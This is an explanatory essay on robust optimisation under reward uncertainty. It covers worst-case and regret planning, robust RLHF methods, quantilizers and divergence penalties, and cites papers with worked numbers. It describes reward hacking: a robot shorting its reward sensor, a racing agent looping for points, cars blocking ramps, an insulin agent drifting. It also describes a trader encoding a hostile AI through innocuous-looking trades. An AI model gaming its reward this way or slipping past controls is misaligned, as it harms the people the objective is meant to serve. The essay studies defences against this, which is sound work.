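An AI that maximizes the average reward across the functions picks plan A, which scores −5 if R2 is the intended function. An AI that plans for the worst case over R1, R2 and R3 picks modest change, which scores at least 2 under each. But R4 deducts a point for any change, so adding it to the class makes the worst-case planner do nothing.

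Minimax regret still picks modest change when all four functions are in the class. It counts a missed gain as equal to a harm of the same size, and leaving things as they are gives up a possible gain of 10. But modest change scores −1 under R4, which is below the tolerability threshold of 0.

Adding a candidate can never raise a plan's lowest score, so the best score an AI can guarantee falls or stays the same as the class grows. A larger class protects people against more mistakes about what they want, but it can make the AI much less useful. For example, R4 penalizes change only mildly, yet adding it removes a guaranteed gain of 2.

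Minimax regret also depends on the units of each reward function. Multiplying every score under R2 by 10 doesn't change how R2 ranks the plans, but it raises modest change's largest regret to 70, while plan B's stays at 30. Minimax regret then picks plan B, which scores −20 under R1. Changing the units can also change which plan worst-case planning picks, though the set of tolerable plans stays the same.

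None of these rules protects against bad luck, because a policy's score is an average over chance events. Suppose the AI is planning for the worst of R1, R2 and R3, and can choose between plans at random. If it picks plan A one time in sixteen and modest change otherwise, its lowest average score across the three functions rises from 2 to 2.5. But if R2 is the intended function, there is now a one in sixteen chance that the outcome scores −5.

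### At least half the worst possible regret

If the class contains every reward function, any policy has at least half the worst possible regret under at least one of them, according to a theorem that Armstrong and Mindermann cite. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved the theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) for agents that observe a distorted version of their true reward. One of their examples is a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading.

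The proof pairs each reward function R with its opposite, −R. Let M be the best score that any policy can get under R, and m the worst. Under −R every score changes sign, so the best available score is −m. A policy π therefore has these regrets:

- under R: M − V(π; R);
- under −R: V(π; R) − m.

The two regrets add up to M − m for any policy π, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. The worst policy for R has a regret of M − m. The theorem follows by choosing the R with the largest M − m.

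Under R2, for example, the best plan scores 10 and the worst −5. Modest change scores 3, so its regret is 7. Under the opposite of R2, it scores −3 and the best plan, A, scores 5, so its regret is 8. The two regrets add up to 15, as they would for any plan.

Learning doesn't help, because the AI sees the same data in both cases. In Everitt and colleagues' setting, any reading the robot gets in the shower could come from a good state with an accurate sensor or a bad state with a faulty one. If the robot avoids the shower and bakes cakes, the reward for cakes might be the faulty one. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the same argument to an AI that watches people. Such an AI can't tell the sensible interpretation of Ana's coffee drinking from the reversed one.

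The theorem is about regret, which isn't the same as harm. Leaving things as they are has regrets of 10 and 5 under R2 and its opposite, but it scores 0 under both, so it harms nobody under either function. A tolerable outcome is therefore still possible when the class contains every reward function, but a useful one isn't, because any policy that scores above 0 under R scores below 0 under −R. If people will accept a loss of up to 2, the AI can gain at most 2 under any function whose opposite is also in the class.

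Regret can also be unavoidable when the candidate reward functions are not opposites. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an agent that can move between two states, where each candidate rewards being in only one of them. The agent's best option is to alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable reward under either candidate. With ten such states, dividing its time equally would still be best, but it would lose nine tenths.

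So useful guarantees need a restricted class. Everitt and colleagues assume that the learned reward is correct in certain states and wrong in only a limited number of the others. They don't assume that every error is small, because that fails in all their examples. In a boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly. It collected a high reward while losing every race, so the error there was about as large as it could be. They proved that even under their assumptions, an agent that maximises its average estimate of the true reward can have nearly the largest possible regret.

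### Measuring what the feedback leaves open

In Lazzati and Metelli's framework, human feedback restricts the class and the intended use determines which errors matter. For any use, they define a loss L(R, x), which is how badly a choice x turns out if R is the intended function. Their rule is to make the choice whose largest loss over the feasible set is smallest. They call that loss the *uninformativeness* of the feedback:

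uninformativeness = min over x of (max over feasible R of L(R, x)).

When the AI has to choose a policy, the loss is the policy's regret, so the rule becomes minimax regret. In the four-plan example the uninformativeness is 8. Feedback that ruled out R2 would reduce it to 1, because plan A would be the best plan under R1 and R3 and only one point below the best under R4. Feedback that ruled out R3 would reduce it only to 7. The measure could help designers decide which question to ask people next. But low uninformativeness doesn't make a plan tolerable, since plan A still scores −1 under R4.

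If the AI has to output a reward function rather than a policy, the safest choice may be one that the feedback has ruled out. Suppose the feedback shows that people value either apples or pears, but not both. The reward function closest to both possibilities assigns half the value to each fruit, even though nobody values both.

Rob-ReL, the algorithm in their paper, only estimates how strongly someone prefers one policy to another and doesn't choose a policy. It searches the feasible set for the reward function that most favours policy 1 and the one that most favours policy 2. Each gives a gap in score between the policies, and Rob-ReL reports the midpoint of the two gaps. The largest possible error is half the distance between them.

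The experiment simulates a person, Alice, and a three-lane road on which a traveller meets balls, squares and triangles over five steps. Alice values these items at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The algorithm, Rob-ReL, doesn't know these values, but it gets six pieces of feedback consistent with them. It has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. The feasible set allows anything from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL reports the midpoint, 0.2, with a largest possible error of 0.82. An algorithm that picked an arbitrary feasible function could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

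The range includes both positive and negative numbers, so six pieces of feedback didn't establish which policy Alice prefers. An AI that had to choose between them would lose at most 0.62 by steering right or 1.02 by steering left.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with enough data, Rob-ReL's error exceeds the uninformativeness by no more than a small tolerance, with high probability. The data it needs grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions. But the proof requires at least one reward function to satisfy every piece of feedback with a margin. People contradict themselves and one another, so there may be no such function. The algorithm also works from a complete list of states and actions, which nobody could write down for a chatbot.

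### Training against every correlated proxy

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build the candidate class around one imperfect reward function, the proxy. Designers also supply a reference policy and a number r, the correlation between the proxy and the intended reward in the situations the reference policy gets into. The class contains every reward function that has this correlation with the proxy, and Liu and colleagues train the policy against the worst function in the class. The correlation-based definition comes from *Correlated Proxies*, but that paper's method, ORPO, maximises the proxy itself and penalises departures from the reference policy.

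They found an exact formula for the worst case. Rescale every reward function so that, under the reference policy, its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. A policy's lowest score over the class is then

r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²),

where P is its average proxy reward and D is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far its visit counts are from those of the reference policy. To compute D, take how many times more often the policy visits each state and action than the reference policy does, subtract 1, square the result, and average over the reference policy's visits.

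The formula comes from splitting a candidate reward function into r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder uncorrelated with the proxy. The policy's departure from the reference policy also splits into a part of size P that follows the proxy and a part of size √(D − P²) that doesn't. In the worst case, the remainder penalises exactly the second part.

Suppose r is 0.6 and the reference policy gives four answers equally often, which the proxy scores 1, 1, −1 and −1. A policy that always gives the first answer has a P of 1 and a D of 3, so its lowest score is 0.6 − 0.8 × 1.41 = −0.53. A policy that gives each of the first two answers half the time has the same P but a D of 1, so its lowest score is 0.6. Both policies get the same proxy score, but the second does better in the worst case because it doesn't rely on a single answer.

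Rare actions carry a much larger penalty. If the reference policy takes an action once in 10,000 steps and the proxy scores it 10, a policy that always takes it could score as low as about −34, even with a correlation of 0.9. The penalty guards against rare but disastrous errors that tests on ordinary behaviour can miss.

The reference policy's lowest score is 0, so the best policy by this formula must do at least as well as the reference policy under every function in the class. The guarantee holds only if r is right and the new policy avoids anything the reference policy never does. The correlation does not limit rewards outside the reference policy's experience, so the worst case there is arbitrarily bad.

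Liu and colleagues tested their method on five tasks. Scores in the table are in standard deviations of reward, with the reference policy at 0. For the chatbot task, a reward model with 8 billion parameters stands in for the intended function, and one with 70 million is the proxy.

| Task | Intended score, ORPO | Intended score, new method | Worst-case score, ORPO | Worst-case score, new method |
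|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic response | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Blood glucose control | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The new method's worst-case scores are better on all five tasks, and its intended scores are lower on three. But all its worst-case scores are below 0, so none of these policies is guaranteed to match the reference policy. Copying the reference policy would have given a worst-case score of 0, so training didn't find the policy with the best worst-case score. One source of error is the visit counts, which a neural network has to estimate. Liu and colleagues found that training this network more thoroughly made ORPO's policies more robust too.

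A second version of the method assumes that the intended reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration in the traffic task. This shrinks the class, and the resulting policies have positive worst-case scores of 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. Those figures assume that people care only about the features in the proxy. When the worst case could use the features of the intended reward instead, the scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17, so the guarantee depended on having the right list of features.

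Performance also depends heavily on r. In the tomato task, the reference policy scores 5.96 on the original scale. Policies trained with r between 0.2 and 0.6 scored from 6.7 to 8.2, but the policy trained with r of 0.1 scored 0.13, and those trained with r of 0.7 or more scored about 1 or less. Liu and colleagues attribute the failures at low r to excessive caution and those at high r to too much trust in the proxy. But caution alone should lead back to the reference policy, which scores far higher than 0.13.

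They have no principled way to set r, but they suggest estimating it from a sample of the reference policy's behaviour for which the true reward is known, then planning for the lower end of the confidence interval. People could supply such a sample only where they can judge the results well.

### Worst-case regret for chatbots

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that planning for the lowest score makes chatbots too cautious, and that chatbots should instead plan for the largest regret. For each prompt, they assume that the true average scores of the possible answers differ from the learned ones by no more than a fixed total, the error budget. The Wasserstein distance in the title measures the difference between probability distributions, but their problem reduces to this budget.

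Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with learned scores of 3, 2 and 0, and the error budget is 2. The next table compares three policies.

| Rule | Chance of each answer | Average learned score | Lowest possible score | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the learned scores | 100%, 0%, 0% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Plan for the lowest score | 50%, 50%, 0% | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Plan for the largest regret | 75%, 25%, 0% | 2.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

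The paper compares the rule for regret to filling a container with water. Each answer except the best gets a probability proportional to how far its learned score exceeds a threshold, and the best answer gets the remaining probability. A larger budget lowers the threshold, so more answers get some probability.

Planning for the lowest score subtracts the budget times the largest probability, whichever answer has it, so it pushes the policy towards spreading probability evenly across answers. Wang and colleagues proved that if the learned scores rank the answers correctly, planning for regret gives a true score at least as high as planning for the lowest score. This is useful for RLHF because human comparisons train reward models mainly to rank answers.

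They tested the idea on a language model with half a billion parameters. They trained it with one reward model and measured quality with a separate, stronger one, which agreed with the first on 85.7 per cent of pairs. Averaged over five runs, planning for regret raised the score from the stronger reward model by 1.43 at its peak, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, a standard training method, and 0.79 for planning for the lowest score.

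Planning for regret gives a better peak but doesn't guarantee a tolerable result. If the threshold in the three-answer example were 1.4, planning for the lowest score would meet it and planning for regret would not. In the experiment, quality could still fall if training went on too long, and the researchers needed the stronger reward model to find the peak. They also used it to set the initial error budget. Developers with a reward model good enough to size the class this way could train with it directly, unless it was too slow or expensive.

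Their proofs limit regret only if the true reward function lies in the class. The limit is twice the allowed error, multiplied by a factor that grows when good policies give answers that are rare in the reward model's training data.

A very large error budget also pushes the policy toward a uniform choice among all possible answers, nearly all of which are gibberish. With Liu and colleagues' class of reward functions, a cautious AI falls back on the reference policy, and when every candidate is measured against inaction, it falls back on doing nothing. Here, however, the error budget applies equally to every possible answer, so the AI has no answer it knows to be safe.

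### When averaging is good enough

Worst-case planning can give up so much that it's worth asking when an AI could maximise the average instead. Armstrong has argued that maximising the average is often already the right response to uncertainty, even when the result looks one-sided.

Suppose a robot has 100 hours to spend in two rooms. Under one candidate reward function only hours in the left room count, and under the other only hours in the right room. The robot gives the first a 51 per cent chance of being the intended one, so it spends all 100 hours in the left room. Someone who wanted it in the right room would be unhappy. But before anyone knew which candidate would look more likely, the same person might have accepted the rule of following the more likely one. That rule gives them about an even chance of 100 hours in the room they want, while splitting the time evenly guarantees fewer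 than 50, because the robot loses time moving between rooms.

The case for averaging weakens if each extra hour in the correct room adds less reward than the one before. Suppose the reward is the square root of the hours spent there. The plan with the best average spends 52 hours in the left room and 48 in the right, which scores 7.2 under one candidate and 6.9 under the other. Spending all the time in the left room scores 10 under the first and 0 under the second. Maximising the average therefore gives nearly the same plan as worst-case planning, which divides the time equally. Even without diminishing returns, an averaging robot would compromise if a place between the rooms earned 60 per cent of the full reward under both candidates.

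An AI that averages over the right candidates, with the right probabilities and the right rate of diminishing returns, might not need a separate rule for caution. Each of those conditions can fail. A learning process that favours simple functions gives human wants too little weight if they are complicated, and none if it leaves them out. Unlikely candidates can also dominate the average if the AI can score highly on them. A function with a 2 per cent chance of being the intended one and a top score of 1,000 can add 20 to the average, while one with a 98 per cent chance and a top score of 10 can add at most 9.8. Rescaling the functions so that their best scores are equal removes this problem, but different ways of rescaling give different answers.

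In the forum post *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong asks how much an AI would gain from knowing only that its reward function is a proxy. He writes the true function as the proxy plus an unknown error. If every error is as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel on average and the AI maximises the proxy as though it were the true function. But people usually also expect that maximising the proxy would be worse than some default behaviour. A nail factory that maximised its output of straight pieces of metal, for instance, would make very few usable nails. This knowledge rules out many of the possible errors, so the rest no longer cancel.

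A commenter replied that an AI could get around the restriction by finding another policy. Suppose a policy scores 10 on the proxy with an error of either 20 or −20. If the AI learns that this policy is worse than doing nothing, it can infer that the error is −20 and reject the policy. But a slightly different policy that scores 9.9 and has an independent error still averages 9.9, so the AI picks that one. The restriction helps only if errors on similar policies are correlated, which requires knowing something about the structure of human wants. Armstrong accepts that the restriction isn't enough to find the true function, and proposes adding more of what people know about how proxies fail.

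### Low impact as a side effect

Many accidents come from side effects that designers never thought to mention, and worst-case planning can avoid some of these without a definition of harm. Suppose a robot has a task whose value everyone agrees on. Its actions also change other things, and people may like or dislike each change, with a weight anywhere between −b and b per unit. The worst candidate always objects to every change at full strength, so a plan's lowest score is

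value of the task − b × total size of the side effects.

Planning for the worst is then the same as adding a penalty for impact. Suppose a parcel is worth 5 to its owner if the robot takes a short route through a garden and 4 if it takes a longer path. The short route changes two features of the garden by one unit each. With b at 3, the short route scores 5 − 6 = −1 and the path scores 4, so the robot takes the path. It doesn't need to know whether people care about the garden. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggested that an AI should hold constant whatever its reward function leaves out. Planning for the worst does this for any feature on the designers' list, even if nobody has decided how much the feature matters.

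But every action changes something. If the path also changed twenty minor features by a tenth of a unit each, its lowest score would be −2, and the robot would stay where it was. If b were 0.4, it would go through the garden. Worst-case planning therefore produces low impact, but the designers still have to choose b, which sets how large an objection to allow for.

The method also relies on a harmless default. A delivery robot can stop in the hallway without hurting anyone, but a surgical robot in the middle of an operation can't. If a safe outcome scores 0, continuing may score below 0 under one candidate reward function and stopping below 0 under another. No plan then scores at least 0 under both, so worst-case planning finds the least bad plan, which may still be intolerable.

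### If the intended function is missing

Every guarantee from worst-case planning depends on the class covering the intended function. Suppose the class is R1, R2 and R3, but the intended function is outside it and gives modest change a score of −30. The AI still picks modest change and calculates a lowest score of 2. Testing the plan against every function in the class would not reveal the problem.

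The class can contain a close approximation of the intended function instead of the function itself. If some candidate's score for every policy is within e of the intended function's score, then under the intended function the worst-case plan scores at most e below its calculated minimum. For example, if the calculated minimum is 2 and e is 0.5, the plan is guaranteed to score at least 1.5. As with a single learned function, the hard part is keeping the error small on every policy and not just on average.

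If a plan scores at least 0 under R1 and R3, it also scores at least 0 under 2 × R1 + R3, or any other sum with positive weights, because no term in the sum can be negative. Designers who know what people value but not how much can therefore list one reward function for each thing. Any plan that scores at least 0 under all of them also scores at least 0 however those things are weighted. This makes the class much easier to write, but it rules out every trade-off. For example, a plan to build a hospital that people badly want would be rejected if it removed one parking space they value.

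This protection covers only things that at least one candidate reward function includes. If people also care about the view from the hill and no candidate includes it, the AI will build on the hill whenever that raises the lowest score even slightly.

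## Does optimising less hard give a guarantee?

Worst-case planning protects people only against reward functions included in the class. An AI could instead limit how far it departs from a baseline policy, a known and trusted way of acting. Its designers could then cap the harm it does without listing everything it might harm, but the cap depends on how much harm the baseline does.

### A random choice from the best actions

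Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called a quantilizer in 2015. A maximiser takes the action with the highest learned score. A quantilizer ranks the actions the baseline policy might take, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to how often the baseline takes it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a maximiser that has to make money on the stock market, whether or not this causes a crash. A quantilizer with a human baseline and a q of 0.01 would choose at random from the best 1 per cent of trades a person might make.

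Write P₀(a) for the chance that the baseline takes action a, and P(a) for the chance that the quantilizer does. The quantilizer spreads all its probability over a fraction q of the baseline's behaviour, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely:

P(a) ≤ P₀(a) / q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is 0 or more. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

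expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the baseline.

The derivation holds for any c, so the guarantee covers every harm function at once, including the harm measured by any candidate for the intended reward function. Designers don't need to list the candidates or give them probabilities. But the guarantee is relative to ordinary human behaviour, so if that behaviour does a lot of harm under some candidate, the quantilizer may do 1/q times as much.

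No other rule with the same guarantee gets a higher learned score than a quantilizer. If a rule made one action more than 1/q times as likely as the baseline does, and all the harm came from that action, the guarantee would fail. So a rule with the guarantee cannot exceed that limit for any action, and it scores highest by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows, as a quantilizer does.

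Best-of-n search, which some chatbot developers use, has a similar guarantee. It can choose an answer only if the model draws it, so each answer becomes at most n times as likely, and the expected harm is at most n times the original model's. Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit on expected harm as a quantilizer with a q of 0.01. The quantilizer does slightly better on the learned score, since its average choice beats 99.5 per cent of the original model's answers, compared with 99.0 per cent for best-of-100.

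### How repetition wears the promise out

If the baseline causes a catastrophe once in 10,000 decisions and q is 0.01, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 100 decisions. It reaches that limit if every catastrophic action ranks in the top 1 per cent.

If it makes 100 such decisions independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is up to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. Copying the baseline 100 times carries a risk of about 1 per cent. The designers would have to raise q to about 0.2 to keep the total risk below 5 per cent, and copy the baseline to keep it at 1 per cent.

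In that example the expected number of catastrophes is still only 100 times the baseline's, because each decision does its own harm. The multiple can grow much larger when harm depends on a combination of decisions. Taylor describes a game in which the AI names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount, while the baseline names numbers at random. The AI plays twice, with a q of one eighth. If it treats the two rounds as one decision, it picks a pair of numbers that add up to at least 1.5, and no pair becomes more than 8 times as likely as under the baseline. If it treats them separately, it names two numbers above 0.875, and each such pair becomes 64 times as likely. Over 100 separate decisions with a q of 0.01, a particular sequence could become 10²⁰⁰ times as likely.

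She also imagines an AI that buys or sells one share every minute, with a baseline that is equally likely to do either. No single trade can be more than twice as likely as under the baseline. But if another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, then runs the result as a program after a million trades, the AI's trades could spell out the code of a hostile AI.

Treating a whole sequence as one decision preserves the guarantee but makes the AI much less useful. In a 100-round version of the number game, a quantilizer that applied a q of 0.01 to the whole game would average about 0.58 per round, compared with 0.995 if it applied the same q to each round and 0.5 for the baseline. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to multi-step tasks and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that the costs of different decisions are independent, which rules out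 cases like the share trader.

### Choosing how much to optimise

A limit on harm does not by itself make the outcome tolerable, because the AI also has to do some good. Let k be the average harm that the baseline does and the learned function fails to count. If the learned function never underrates an action, the quantilizer's intended score is at least

(average learned score of the top fraction q) − k/q.

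Suppose the baseline's actions have learned scores spread evenly between 0 and 10.

| Fraction kept, q | Average learned score | Guaranteed intended score if k is 0.1 | Guaranteed intended score if k is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the baseline) | 5 | 4.9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 8.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.01 | 9.95 | −0.05 | −90 |

The best q is about 0.14 if k is 0.1 and about 0.45 if k is 1, so the designers need to know k to set q. But k measures what their learned function leaves out, and they can see only the learned score, which keeps rising as q falls, even past the best value.

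Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that a quantilizer gives the best guarantee of this kind if there is a limit on how far the learned function can underrate an action. If the limit is instead on how far it can overrate one, either full optimisation or copying the baseline gives a better guarantee. If there is no limit in either direction, only copying the baseline gives any guarantee.

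The last case matters because hidden benefits can cancel hidden harms. Suppose half of the baseline's actions turn out 1,000 better than the learned function predicts and the other half 1,000 worse. The errors average 0, so copying the baseline loses nothing on average, but a quantilizer that kept only the worse half would lose 1,000. Taylor worried that ordinary actions might have large, unforeseen consequences in both directions.

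Carey also trained quantilizers on human demonstrations of three simulated tasks. In one, the learned function rewarded a car in a valley for being far to the right, when the aim was to reach the finish quickly. In another, it rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which players can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designers didn't want. In all three tasks, quantilizers did better on the intended reward than full optimisers. But in the car and pinball tasks they did somewhat worse than imitating the demonstrations, even though pinball was the only task where the theory gave them a guarantee. In the hopping task, only the quantilizer with a q of 0.01 clearly beat imitation.

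### Penalties for leaving the baseline

Many training methods subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from the baseline. *When to use quantilization* points out that an AI may still settle on one fixed action under some of these penalties. If the baseline spreads its choices evenly over a million actions, always taking one of them makes that action a million times as likely, so the limit on harm becomes a million times the baseline's harm.

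In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan link the size of the penalty to the quality of the learned function. They call a function a proxy if its rewards have a positive correlation r with the intended ones in the situations the baseline reaches. They count a result worse than the baseline as reward hacking only if the AI optimised a proxy, so an AI that does badly by optimising the exact opposite of the intended function isn't reward hacking.

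One example is a fleet of self-driving cars sharing a road with human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short journeys as long as people drive normally. But cars that maximise average speed learn to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway speeds up while the drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

Measure each gain over the baseline in standard deviations of the baseline's rewards, and let D be the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' visit counts. Then

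intended gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √D).

The proof splits the proxy the way Liu and colleagues split a candidate function. The part uncorrelated with the intended reward can contribute at most √(1 − r²) × √D to the proxy gain, so the rest must come from the intended reward. If r is 0.9 and the proxy gain is 2, the gain in intended reward is at least 1.25 when D is 4. When D is 25, the bound falls to −0.2, so the policy could be worse than the baseline.

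Designers who know r can therefore compute the bound and keep a policy only if the bound is above 0. The formula also suggests using a stronger penalty when the correlation is lower. But like Liu and colleagues' guarantee, the bound holds only if r is right and the policy does nothing that the baseline never does. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that guaranteeing an improvement over the baseline is difficult in general.

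The penalty for departing from the baseline policy has to compare the situations a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes. In a task from Laidlaw and colleagues, an AI gives insulin to simulated patients with diabetes, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The AI learned to give slightly less at each step. Its actions stayed close to the baseline's, but the small differences added up and took glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based only on actions can guarantee an improvement in intended reward. An agent that works through many steps has this problem, but a chatbot that gives a single answer doesn't, because its answer is the whole episode.

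They also prefer chi-squared divergence to KL divergence, the usual choice in RLHF, because chi-squared penalises actions the baseline rarely takes much more heavily. If a policy always takes an action the baseline takes once in 10,000 times, the KL divergence is 9.2 and the chi-squared divergence is 9,999.

The table gives the median intended reward over five runs for their main comparisons. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

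| Task | Baseline | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on visits | Trained on intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose control | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

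Optimising the proxy without a penalty was worse than the baseline every time. The chi-squared penalty on visits beat the baseline on all five tasks, while the KL penalty on actions made no clear difference in the pandemic and glucose tasks. However, each figure is for the penalty strength that gave the highest intended reward, and designers couldn't choose it that way without knowing the intended reward function.

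### Is there always a right amount?

Marklund and colleagues proved that an AI can do some good even with very little information about what people want, if its optimisation is limited by the right amount. They call this Goldilocks' law. Their AI starts with a random choice among the best policies available to an agent that knows nothing about the world or what people want. It then shifts probability towards the policies that score higher on the learned function, by an amount that depends on a number λ, the optimisation pressure. However little information the designers can convey, some learned function that conveys no more than this, combined with some positive λ, gives a higher average intended score than the starting point. The theorem requires only that some of the starting policies are really better than others.

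In the proof, the learned function is the intended one multiplied by a small fraction η, plus random noise. The noise is as likely to favour bad policies as good ones, so optimising slightly for the learned function raises the intended score on average. When λ is close to 0, the score rises at a rate of η times the variance of the starting policies' intended scores. For example, if the AI starts out equally likely to choose a policy worth 0 or one worth 1, and η is 0.1, a λ of 0.1 raises the average score from 0.5 to about 0.5025.

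The theorem establishes that a suitable function and λ exist, but it gives no method for finding them. If the learned function has systematic errors, even slight optimisation may make things worse, as it would if the function were the reverse of the intended one. The improvement is also an average over what people might want, so the result could still be intolerable under some of those possibilities.

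In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) report that under best-of-n and similar methods, the average intended reward either moves in one direction throughout as n grows or changes direction exactly once. It may therefore rise and then fall, and the value of n at the peak is called the hacking threshold.

As stated, the theorem applies to any bounded intended reward, but it needs a further condition, such as that the intended reward has only one peak when plotted against the learned score. Suppose an answer has an intended reward of 1 if its learned score lies between the 50th and 60th percentiles or between the 99th and 99.5th, and 0 otherwise. The average intended reward under best-of-n peaks at n = 2, falls, and then rises to a higher peak at about n = 138, which a designer who stopped at the first decline would miss.

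Even if average quality has a single peak as the number of answers drawn, n, increases, the peak's position depends on where the learned score's errors lie. Suppose an answer's quality equals its percentile on the learned score, from 0 to 1, except that the top 5 per cent of answers are worthless. The highest-scoring of n answers then has an average quality of n/(n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹. This rises from 0.45 with one answer to 0.62 with four, then falls to 0.006 with 100. If only the top 1 per cent were worthless, the best n would be 9 or 10. A designer who assumed 1 per cent and drew 10 answers would get an average quality of 0.52 if the true figure was 5 per cent.

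Khalaf and colleagues find the threshold with the HedgeTune algorithm, which needs a set of answers scored by both the reward model and the intended reward. They suggest using a stronger reward model or a language model as a judge for this one-time calibration. This protects against the weaker reward model's errors, except those the judge shares.

In one test, a reward model's scores were altered to run opposite to the intended reward, but only among the top 5 per cent of 60,000 answers. Soft best-of-n, which picks at random from n answers but favours those with higher scores, then earned about 10 per cent more intended reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. When reward models were trained on preferences with a quarter of the labels wrong, some were at odds with the intended reward from the start, and for those it was best not to optimise at all.

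### Every penalty assumes something about errors

Jeremy Gillen, an AI safety researcher, argues that softer optimisation makes alignment easier because the learned reward function can then be imperfect. In the example with scores from 0 to 10, the guaranteed score stays at 0 or above if k is at most q times the average learned score. That allows a k of about 0.1 if q is 0.01, 0.95 if q is 0.1, and 3.75 if q is 0.5. Raising q therefore means that more learned functions lead to a tolerable result. Gillen thinks the function might even cover only a single task, such as running a laboratory experiment, because the AI would avoid plans far from anything in its data.

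He also proposes using the learned model's measured error to decide how hard the AI should optimise. Designers test the model on fresh examples of ordinary behaviour to find an upper limit on its average error there. The further a policy moves from ordinary behaviour, the larger the error could be, so more functions could be the intended one. The AI picks the policy with the highest worst-case score across those functions. The result is often a quantilizer, but sometimes the AI also avoids the very highest-scoring options because its estimates there are too uncertain.

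A commenter replied that almost any penalty is the best response to some worst-case problem, so showing that a penalty is optimal in this sense proves little. The question is which worst case designers should care about. The mathematics supports this. Let h be the amount by which the learned function overrates an action. Each method protects against every error that satisfies a particular limit on the baseline's behaviour:

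- a quantilizer limits the average of h, where h is never negative;
- a chi-squared penalty limits the average of h²;
- a KL penalty of strength β limits the average of e^(h/β).

These limits allow extreme errors at very different rates. If each average can be at most 1 and β is 1, an action overrated by 100 could make up 1 in 100 of the baseline's actions under the quantilizer's limit and 1 in 10,000 under the chi-squared limit. Under the KL limit, it would have to be rarer than 1 in 10⁴³. A KL penalty therefore relies on extreme errors almost never occurring in ordinary behaviour, so it can fail when errors have heavy tails, as Kwa and colleagues found.

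Gillen agreed with the commenter but thinks his own version has the advantage that designers can measure the limit instead of guessing it. But the limit is hard to measure when the harm is rare, because a test of ordinary behaviour will probably miss a disastrous action that occurs one time in a million. People would also have to score the tested actions correctly.

### Baselines and competitors

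All these methods need a baseline that is already safe. If people cause a catastrophe in one of every 1,000 decisions, a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 may cause one in 10. The baseline can also change in response to the system. A commenter on "When to use quantilization" compares quantilizing to hiring a teacher at random from those whose students score above some threshold. This works if only a few teachers inflate the scores, but it no longer limits the damage if they all learn to teach to the test.

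A safe baseline also limits what the AI can achieve. Suppose a human researcher would find a cure for a disease once in a trillion attempts. To find it reliably, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a trillion, but then its harm could be a trillion times the baseline's. The limit applies equally to good and bad novel actions, because a quantilizer can distinguish them only by the learned score. MIRI mentions a possible way round this, requiring low impact only in a restricted domain and letting the AI have a large effect elsewhere, but the designers would then have to know which domain needs protecting.

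Quantilizers are also hard to build. With a q of 0.01, an AI could draw 10,000 possible actions and pick one of the best 100 at random, but a very small q would require too many draws. Training a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a reply to a comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than something engineers could build.

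Some critics think limited optimisation fails even in principle. One commenter argues that an AI that wants only a few trillion paperclips might still decide that removing people was the surest way to get them. That is a good objection to an AI that accepts any good-enough plan, but it is weaker against a quantilizer, which would rarely choose such a plan if the baseline almost never did. MIRI makes a similar point about an AI that might build a maximiser to do its work. If the baseline would do that once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 would do it at most once in 10,000.

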